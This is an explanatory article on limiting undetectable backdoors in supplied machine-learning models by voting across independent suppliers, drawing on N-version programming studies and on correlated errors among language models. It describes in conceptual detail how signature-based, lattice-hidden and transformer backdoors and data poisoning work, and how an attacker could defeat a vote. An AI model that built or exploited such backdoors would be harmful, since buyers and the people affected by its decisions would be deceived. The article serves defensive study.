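# Using models from independent suppliers to limit undetectable backdoors

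## Undetectable backdoors and the case for several suppliers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger, which is a feature or pattern chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the model works normally. This is dangerous when an organisation relies on testing to judge a model from a supplier, another organisation that trains the model and either hands it over or serves it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can build a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal.

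So a buyer needs a defense that works even if she never finds the backdoor. One proposal borrows a method from aircraft and nuclear reactor software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run, and the system acts only on a result that enough of them agree on. For models, that means buying from several suppliers.

### Training by an outside supplier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the situation most later work assumes. A user sends a trainer her training data and a description of the neural network she wants. The trainer sends back the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the network on examples she has kept back and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. A malicious trainer therefore has to produce a network that passes this test but errs whenever the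 trigger is present.

Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. The backdoor reduced the network's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. It also survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, where the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. They planted the backdoor mainly by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that make the model misbehave.

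For some years, researchers developed detectors for new backdoors, then new backdoors to evade those detectors. "Undetectable" meant only that existing detectors had missed the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a definition of undetectability that they could use in proofs, and they motivated it with the example of a bank.

Suppose a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The classifier performs well on cases the bank kept back for testing. But the supplier has built it so that a tiny change to any application, say in the least significant bits of the requested amount, makes the classifier approve it. The supplier can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which bits to change. Spot checks will not uncover this, because an ordinary application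 has practically no chance of having the right bits by accident. It is a mathematical question whether a more sophisticated check would uncover it.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose the customer has asked for a particular honest training algorithm, Train. Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same data as Train and returns a classifier and a secret key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a new input x′, very close to x, on which the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if classifiers from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those from Train. This means that any feasible test, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter n, flags both kinds of classifier equally often, up to a gap that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of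 n.

If Train yields accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell the two algorithms' outputs apart. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can examine. Black-box undetectability means that a tester who can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. White-box undetectability means that she cannot tell even with the full description of the model, including every weight.

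Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many pairs of original inputs and their triggered versions does not help an observer make a new triggered input.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The simplest version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups, with n around 2,048, and chooses a secret bit for each group. A small circuit added beside the original network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, and replaces the network's output only if all n results match the secret bits. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing will almost certainly never find one that does. Anyone who knows the bits can turn any input into a trigger by flipping the signs of at most n coordinates and changing one more to set the desired answer.

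The secret is stored in the network, which is a problem for the attacker because anyone who reads the weights can recover the bits and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature removes that flaw. In a signature scheme, one party holds a secret signing key, and everybody else may have the verification key, which can check signatures but not produce them. The supplier puts only the verification key into the network. The backdoored classifier splits each input into a message w, a bit y and a signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y together, the classifier outputs the answer that y encodes. Otherwise it outputs whatever the original classifier would have. To use the backdoor, the supplier picks y, signs w and y together, and writes y and the signature into the input, which changes at most n + 1 coordinates for an n-bit signature.

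Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure, and that the resulting backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input requires forging a signature. This holds even for a tester who can query both the clean original and the backdoored copy, and who can read the backdoored model's weights.

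She may well notice the signature checker, though, because the construction does not hide it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover by inspection. She would then know that the model has a backdoor but still not have a trigger. Most natural versions of the backdoor also survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, so a buyer cannot count on such training to remove it.

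### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' method for hiding a backdoor from someone who reads every weight works only for a much narrower class of models. These are networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights stay random, so only the output layer is trained. In the main version, each hidden unit has a random vector g with Gaussian entries and a random shift b, and computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

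The dishonest supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the customer's data and cheats only in the random numbers. It draws each g from a distribution that looks Gaussian, except that the inner product of g with a secret vector s is almost always very close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Adding s, the secret key, to an input therefore shifts the argument of almost every cosine by about 2π times a half-integer, which is an odd multiple of π, so the cosine changes sign. The weighted sum then changes sign too, which flips the answer unless the input was extremely close to the decision boundary.

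Telling the doctored vectors from honestly generated ones is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of that problem for encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers. If the problem is as hard as they assume, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to a customer who holds the training data. Even a proof that the supplier ran exactly this algorithm on this data would not help her unless it also covered the random numbers the algorithm used.

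A similar construction works for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and turn negative ones into zero. It depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a direction of slightly higher variance that involves only a few coordinates. Its guarantee is weaker because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, a tester's advantage goes to zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

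Both random-feature backdoors are replicable. The triggered input x′ is x plus the key, so anyone who obtains both x and x′ can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Language models and other modern networks

The signature construction covers large networks but is visible in the weights, while the random-feature constructions are invisible in the weights but cover only toy networks. These proofs therefore do not provide a backdoor that is invisible in the weights of a large network, the case of most interest today. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues extended the cryptographic approach to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, they did this by compiling cryptographic functions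 directly into the weights. The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that nobody with feasible computing time can find an input that triggers it, even with all the weights. It is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone who examines the weights carefully may still notice something odd. A customer who rents the model through the supplier's service cannot see the weights, so this distinction hardly matters to her.

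Eggen and colleagues have gone some way towards extending their work to modern image classifiers. They take a direction that the network has already learned, one that separates two classes, and amplify it in a single layer. They did this in a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, two common designs, and none of the five defences they tried neutralised the backdoor without making the model useless. It is still a conjecture that nobody can detect such a backdoor, and the evidence supports only the claim that it is hard to find.

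The supplier is the greatest concern because all of these attacks need control over the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor introduced only through poisoned labels cannot have this kind of hardness, so a stranger who only adds mislabelled examples to a public dataset is in a weaker position.

### N-version design and the voter

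Engineers long ago faced a milder form of this problem in software bugs that testing had missed. The standard remedy for random hardware failures is to run three identical machines and take the majority output. This doesn't work for software bugs because a copy of a program contains all the bugs of the original (Avizienis, 1990, *Software Fault Tolerance*).

Three copies of a model contain the same backdoors as the original. Goldwasser and colleagues even use triplication to help the attacker. They make any network, backdoored or not, resist later adjustment by placing three copies of it side by side and outputting the majority. A small change to any single weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged and any backdoor remains.

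N-version design avoids this by having separate teams build the same function and combining the results. Avizienis began work on it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. The teams work from one specification and may not discuss the work with each other, and where practical they use different algorithms, programming languages and tools. The idea dates back to at least 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate people do the same calculation, preferably by different methods.

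The voter is the component that compares the versions' outputs and decides what to act on. With two versions, it can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it, so the system has to abstain, either by giving no output or by going to a safe fallback such as a shutdown or a human decision. With three versions, the voter can use a two-out-of-three rule, acting on an output only if at least two versions give it. One faulty version is then outvoted and the service continues. The system never has to abstain under this rule if the only possible answers are yes and no, because at least two versions must agree, but with more possible answers all three can differ.

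The designer has to prevent two versions from giving the same wrong answer at the same time. Using separate teams makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same few families of bugs recurring across programs written by different AI coding agents, although majority voting still improved reliability.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) applies Byzantine fault tolerance to AI by running several models on one task and having a separate module take the majority answer. It suggests making the models different by, for example, varying the architecture, the subset of training data and the random initialisation. These are sensible precautions against honest mistakes, but they don't help against a dishonest supplier that trains all the models, because it can put a backdoor into each. Limiting that risk requires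 models trained by different suppliers.

### Why the vote needs no detection

Suppose the bank now buys loan classifiers from three suppliers and uses a two-out-of-three vote, and one supplier has planted the signature backdoor. Comparing the three models before an attack will tell the bank nothing about the backdoor. Then a fraudster submits an application with a signature hidden in the low-order bits. The compromised classifier approves it. The other two contain no verification key, so for them the altered bits barely change the figures, and they still refuse the loan. The bank therefore refuses it by two votes to one, without anyone there needing to know about the attack.

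This does not conflict with the theorems, because undetectability limits what a tester can find without the key. To use the backdoor, an attacker has to give the target system an input made with the key, and from then on the key's secrecy no longer protects the backdoor.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make the same argument for models that generate text, images or code. (Zamir also helped devise the 2022 backdoors.) Their method combines k models, of which at least s are safe, without anyone needing to know which ones. An attacker must then plant the same backdoor, triggered by the same prompt, in more than k − s of the models. If two of three models are safe, for example, the attacker must plant it in at least two. They expect the method to work less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training,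 because some jailbreaks work on many suppliers' models at once, whereas a backdoor's trigger works only on the models in which somebody planted it.

Models without backdoors disagree on many ordinary inputs, so when the vote overrules one model's approval, that is weak evidence that the model's supplier cheated. Even a confirmed trigger may be of little use, because if the backdoor is non-replicable, the bank cannot use the triggers it has caught to find others. The bank has to put every decision to a vote for as long as the compromised model stays in service. Voting is one of several defences that do not require detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss others, including proofs of correct training and adding noise to the input.

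### Five premises

The argument goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. Not all suppliers are compromised. A two-out-of-three vote in fact needs more than this, namely that at most one of them is, since two compromised models can outvote the clean one. No test can establish it, because a test that could would also find the backdoor. The buyer has to reason from what she knows about the suppliers and what they share. Avizienis already warned of separate teams using the same faulty compiler. A single cause of this kind, able to compromise several models at once, is a common-mode exposure. For models the obvious candidates are a shared dataset, a shared tool, or a shared base model, which is a pretrained model from which others are made by further training.

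2. Compromised models do not respond to the same input in the same way. If two unrelated attackers have each got into one supplier, they hold different keys, and an input signed with one key has no effect on the other model. If one attacker has got into both suppliers, he can give both models the same backdoor, and a single trigger then carries the vote.

3. Clean models answer triggered inputs correctly. In a yes-or-no decision a single mistake by one clean model is enough for the attacker, since the compromised model supplies the second vote. Say that each of two clean classifiers wrongly approves 5% of the applications it should refuse, and that their errors are unrelated. The attack then works on about 9.8% of such applications (1 − 0.95²), against practically all of them when the bank relies on the backdoored model alone. A real attacker would do better than that by choosing borderline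 cases. There is some comfort in how little a trigger has to change: Goldwasser and colleagues calculate that their backdoors need far smaller changes than the general geometry of classifiers requires for a natural misclassification. Real networks can be more fragile than the geometry requires, though, and people have fooled honest ones with changes too small to see.

4. Outputs can be compared. For "approve" and "refuse" this is trivial. For numbers and short texts, voters in N-version systems allow a set tolerance and ignore differences such as extra spaces. Two honest language models asked for a page of text or code will almost never produce the same one, which is why Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities that the models assign to a single candidate answer.

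5. The voter and what surrounds it are sound. The bank may have three classifiers, but it probably has one voter, one program that feeds applications to all three, and one procedure for disputed cases. An attacker who can alter the voter does not need a backdoor in any model. Nor does he need to win the vote if the bank sends split decisions to a clerk who is in the habit of approving them.

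## Do independently built systems fail independently?

The estimate that an attacker would succeed on 9.8% of applications assumed that the bank's two clean classifiers make unrelated errors. The assumption also matters when none of the three models has a backdoor. A two-out-of-three vote is then wrong only if at least two models err on the same input, so the benefit of voting depends on how often their errors coincide. If each model errs on one input in a thousand and the errors are unrelated, a given pair errs together on one input in a million.

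Early supporters of N-version design hoped for gains of roughly this size. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls, and Swedish State Railways used the same method for signals around Gothenburg. Some engineers argued that voting among versions would let them test each one less. Someone even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

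### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read up to 100 points of simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and the researchers answered questions only by e-mail to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

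Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases. The students' programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, which is 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight of the 27 failed together on two inputs.

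Programs written on opposite sides of the country could still fail on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would most likely never have failed together.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct with exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Of two programs with this fault, one failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those same inputs. The specification was clear on both points, so Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' grasp of numerical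 analysis and geometry. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that this was not a fair trial of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote them complaining of a "casual programming process", "classroom programmers", and an acceptance test that was far too small for critical software. They thought a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own later study, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

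In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs, and faults in unrelated parts of the code had made their own programs fail on the same inputs. The Los Angeles group had published no analysis of whether its versions failed together more often than chance would predict. A NASA team led by Dave Eckhardt did collect the necessary data, on 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, in the experiment described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that team, which included one of their critics, reached the same conclusion as they had.

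They also objected to the critics' method. The Los Angeles specification ran to 64 pages and fixed the algorithms and many intermediate values, which left the teams little room to differ. It fixed them partly so that the voter could compare the versions at several points. Comparing more of the internal working involves a trade-off, because it requires the versions to be more alike.

The critics were right that short student programs are a poor guide to industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one application they studied. The size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. But only two groups in the dispute ran a statistical test of whether the versions failed independently, and both rejected independence.

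Voting still made failures much less frequent. The average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three, a factor of about 17, and in the NASA experiment it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of about 30. If the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, so assuming independence would have underestimated it by a factor of more than thirty. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, because the system then has no correct result to act on. That measure is fair for an aircraft in flight but too strict for a bank that can send the application to a clerk when the outputs differ.

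*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the field and found clear evidence of some gain in reliability, no agreement on its size, and no remaining support for the assumption that versions fail independently. Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who had been one of the original critics, still described fault correlation as debatable in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

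### Why separate teams fail together

The year before the full results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why one should expect them. Imagine everybody who could write a program to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on input x. One can think of θ(x) as the difficulty of x. Pick one program and one input at random, with the input drawn as it would be in real use. The chance of failure is the average difficulty:

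p = E[θ(X)]

Now pick two programs, separately. On a given input x each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X))

where the last step is just the definition of variance. Independence would give p² alone. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. So two programs can come from teams that have never heard of each other and still fail together too often, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Once one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, and that raises the chance that the other has failed too.

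A small number of hard inputs is enough to do most of the damage. Say that 99% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and the remaining 1% a difficulty of 0.5. Then:

- p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006
- independence predicts a joint failure rate of p² ≈ 0.000036
- the actual rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

Joint failures are about 70 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. When one program fails on an input, the other also fails on it 42% of the time.

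The two-out-of-three vote does even worse. Its failure rate on an input of difficulty θ is 3θ² − 2θ³, which averages 0.5% for these inputs, against 0.6% for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail only 0.01% of the time. On the hard inputs each program fails about half the time, so a majority of three does too, and adding a fourth and fifth version would not change that. On inputs where most programs fail, voting makes failure more likely. At a difficulty of 0.7, a vote among three fails 78% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as more versions are added.

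Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the programs one might have picked. A particular pair can do much better or much worse, so it makes sense to examine the actual pair.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population, so the same inputs are hard for both. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped that condition in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose that one team uses method A and the other uses method B, and that each method has its own difficulty function. By the same steps as before,

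P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance takes the place of the variance. It can be small and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easier than average for B, and the pair then does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

The example above extends to two methods, A and B. For each method, 1% of inputs are hard, and the difficulties are again 0.5 for hard inputs and 0.001 for the rest. The number of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B varies.

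| A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0025 | 70 times as high |
| half | 0.0013 | 35 times as high |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000036 | the same |
| none | 0.000011 | about a third |

The third row corresponds to independence, where the two sets of hard inputs overlap only as much as expected by chance. Halving the overlap is far from enough to reach independence, because joint failures would still be 35 times as frequent as independence predicts.

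*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later extension of the model, calls a negative covariance unlikely in practice but describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. More exactly, one version from each method fails jointly no more often, on average, than two versions from a single method chosen by coin toss. If B is much less reliable than A, though, two versions of A may still be the better pair.

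An obstacle detector that uses a camera and another that uses radar are a plausible example of low covariance, because fog that blocks the camera's view hardly affects the radar. The bank's three suppliers are in a less favourable position because they all use the same application form, and if it omits the fact that would settle a case, that fact is missing for all of them.

### Shared mistakes among language models

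In 2019, a project called NV-DNN applied N-version programming to deep neural networks, using several networks in place of several programs. Public leaderboards now record hundreds of models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can study learned models on a much larger scale than Knight and Leveson could study programs written by students.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards and a data set of their own. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042. For their own data set, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

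The multiple-choice comparison covered only questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which is common between good models. If models picked at random among the wrong answers, they would agree 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, and a third of the time on Helm, where every question has four. The actual averages were 42% on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. All pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the random rate.

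A voter that compares two models can abstain when they give different wrong answers, but it acts on the error when they give the same one. If wrong answers were random, comparing two models would expose 87% of their joint errors on HuggingFace. At the observed rate of agreement between wrong answers, it exposes 58%, and on Helm only 40%. In a yes-or-no decision it exposes none, because two wrong models must give the same answer.

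Kim and colleagues used a regression across all pairs of models to estimate how much it helps to choose a different supplier. When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. The estimate from the résumé data was also positive but too uncertain to be of much use. Sharing a base architecture (the same underlying network design) added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only data set where the architectures were known. These effects are modest compared with the baseline, since two models of average accuracy from different companies still agreed on about 60% of the Helm questions they both got wrong.

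On Helm, accuracy affected agreement on errors more than the supplier did. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13 points on Helm and by 5 on HuggingFace. This is inconvenient for a buyer, who would naturally choose the best model from each of several companies. However, these factors explain only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement. Some pairs agree much more than expected, including one from two companies with no publicly stated link between the models.

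Some of the agreement is harmless, because an answer marked wrong is sometimes right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), a small study, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and found that every pair picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Of the seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, six had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, so they cannot explain a gap as wide as the one Kim and colleagues found. But they probably make up a larger share of the apparent errors of the best models, which make fewer real mistakes, so they may account for part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

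Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a tempting one will attract models that have nothing else in common, just as it attracts people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. It may therefore overstate how similar the models are, but shared errors cause the same problem for a voter whatever their cause.

They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a model. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20 models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole figure. The researchers also tested employers using the latest models from five companies, which is close to what a buyer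 of several suppliers' models would do. Somewhat more applicants were excluded than with randomly chosen models, but far fewer than when all employers used the same model.

Another test used one company's model to grade another's. The grading model systematically overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An organisation that checks its main model against a second supplier's model should expect the second model to approve some of the errors they share.

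### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be expensive, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how often such versions fail together and how much this reduces the benefit of voting.

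Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. Programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, much as Knight and Leveson had used an acceptance test, and the rest were run on about 30 further tests per problem. If failures were independent, two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures. On ordinary inputs, the actual overlap averaged about two standard deviations above that, and the excess was statistically significant for 66% of pairs. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average excess rose to 3.4 standard deviations and the share of significant pairs to 72%.

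Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and measured how much of the gain expected under independence the votes achieved. For each group of programs, they calculated how reliable the vote would be if failures were independent and subtracted the average reliability of the group's members. They then divided the actual gain from voting by this expected gain. A result of 1 means that voting achieved the full expected gain, and 0 means that it achieved none.

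The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. If the programs had failed independently, five would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the result dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. Using different models clearly helped, while using different programming languages helped much less and different prompts hardly at all.

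The choice of models mattered a lot. The best-matched pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. A different pair was the most reliable, scoring 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and no combination beat the best single model.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. Many programs that failed on different tests had the same underlying fault. In one case, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same shortcut of using overall totals where the problem called for looking at how values were arranged on a grid. Counting different patterns of failure would have made these programs look more diverse than they were.

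Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in the same places as other models less often, partly because they avoided simple errors that weaker models had in common. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. A buyer needs to know both how often models fail in the same places and how often they give the same wrong answer, and neither study covers the largest current systems.

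The independence calculation behind the 0.43 figure treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, which they are not. Nogueira and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it would be a serious one if the aim were to show that models copy each other's reasoning. It matters less to a buyer. Eckhardt and Lee argue that uneven difficulty makes separately built systems fail together, and this weakens the vote whether or not the models have anything else in common.

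### What different suppliers guarantee

Models from different suppliers can still fail on the same inputs. Using several suppliers gives some protection against mistakes peculiar to one of them, and the code experiments show that this is a worthwhile gain over taking three outputs from one model. It gives much less protection on inputs that are hard for all the models, where most of the joint errors occur.

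The supplier's name is also a weak guide to how much protection a buyer will get. She would learn more by running the candidate models on the same difficult cases with known answers and counting how often two of them are wrong on the same case. Knight and Leveson needed a million tests because their programs rarely failed, but models that get several percent of cases wrong need far fewer. The cases should come from her own work, because a pair that rarely fails together on exam questions may do so often on loan applications. She should also compare the vote with the best single model on the same cases, since the vote may be no more accurate.

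If she can let the system abstain, she can do better than a two-out-of-three vote. In the example with 1% of hard inputs, suppose that the decision is yes or no and that the system acts only when all three models agree. Its error rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.13%, and it abstains on about 1% of inputs. Most of those are hard inputs, where human review is most useful. The system still acts on the roughly one quarter of hard inputs where all three models happen to agree, and it is wrong on half of those. It cannot distinguish these inputs from the easy ones on which all three models agree and are right.

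## What an attacker must do to defeat a vote

Error rates such as the 0.0007 that Knight and Leveson measured are averages over inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker chooses his input, so the average is a poor guide to what he can do. In the terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the bank's testers estimate the mean of the difficulty θ(x) over ordinary applications, while the attacker looks for one application where θ(x) is as high as possible.

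A backdoor creates the largest possible gap between a model's error rate on ordinary inputs and its error rate on inputs an attacker chooses. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer on every triggered input, but triggered inputs are so rare in ordinary data that its measured error rate doesn't change. The gap can be wide even without a backdoor. For example, the voted system that errs on 0.5% of inputs does so because 1% of inputs are hard and it gets half of those wrong. Someone who has learned what a hard application looks like can send only those and get a wrong answer half the time.

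Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability belongs in security, though some security engineers doubt this because attackers act on purpose. Even if the attacker knows exactly what he is doing, the system's owner does not know what he will try or when he will succeed, and probability is the right way to express that uncertainty. For the bank, the main uncertainty is which of its suppliers somebody has already compromised.

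### One triggered input, three suppliers

An attacker who wants the bank to approve a loan it should refuse tries to plant the same backdoor, with the same trigger, at each of the bank's three suppliers. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. He then sends one application containing the trigger. For now, we assume that clean models always refuse it.

If the bank relies on one model, he gets the loan with probability p. Against a two-out-of-three vote he needs at least two of the models, which has probability

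3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

An attacker can defeat a majority vote among three suppliers' models by compromising exactly two suppliers, which can happen in three ways, or all three, which can happen in one. If each supplier is compromised independently with probability p = 0.01, the attack succeeds with probability about 0.0003, which is about 34 times less than the 0.01 for a single model.

Now add a common-mode exposure, for example a poisoned dataset that all the suppliers use, and let c be the probability that it plants the backdoor in every model at once. The attack succeeds with probability

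c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

With c = 0.001, the risk with voting is about 0.0013. The risk from a single model rises only from 0.01 to 0.011, so the advantage of voting falls from about 34 times to about 8. Using more suppliers does not restore the earlier advantage.

| Suppliers | Votes needed | Risk with no shared cause | Risk with a shared cause of probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
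| 3 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010003 |

Adding more suppliers cannot bring the risk below 0.001. The shared cause becomes the larger part of the risk once c exceeds about 3p², which is 0.0003 here. Above that level, the bank should spend its money on suppliers that have less in common, because a fourth or fifth supplier of the same sort reduces the risk very little.

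The assumption that clean models always refuse is too kind to the bank. Let e be the chance that a clean model wrongly approves this particular application. If the attacker has compromised one supplier, he already has one vote and needs a mistake from either of the two clean models:

3p(1 − p)² × [1 − (1 − e)²]

With e = 0.02 this adds about 0.0012, roughly four times what double compromise contributes. The bank would have to think each supplier about 4% likely to be compromised before double compromise became the bigger worry. Adding up double compromise, the shared cause and the mistakes of clean models gives about 0.0025, so the vote is now only about 4.5 times better than a single model. (These figures count only attacks that use a backdoor. Bad loans also get through by ordinary error, with one model or with three.)

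The bank is better off here if its two clean models make the same mistakes. If they always err together, the second model gives the attacker no extra chance, and the 0.0012 falls to about 0.0006. Shared errors weaken a vote among three clean models, but when one model already votes for the attacker, he needs only one of the other two to err, and he has more chances if they err on different inputs.

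The attacker may also get more than one try. Once he has compromised one supplier, each triggered application has about a 4% chance of approval. If he sends 50 and the errors are unrelated, there is an 87% chance that at least one is approved. He can expect about two approvals with the vote, compared with 50 without it.

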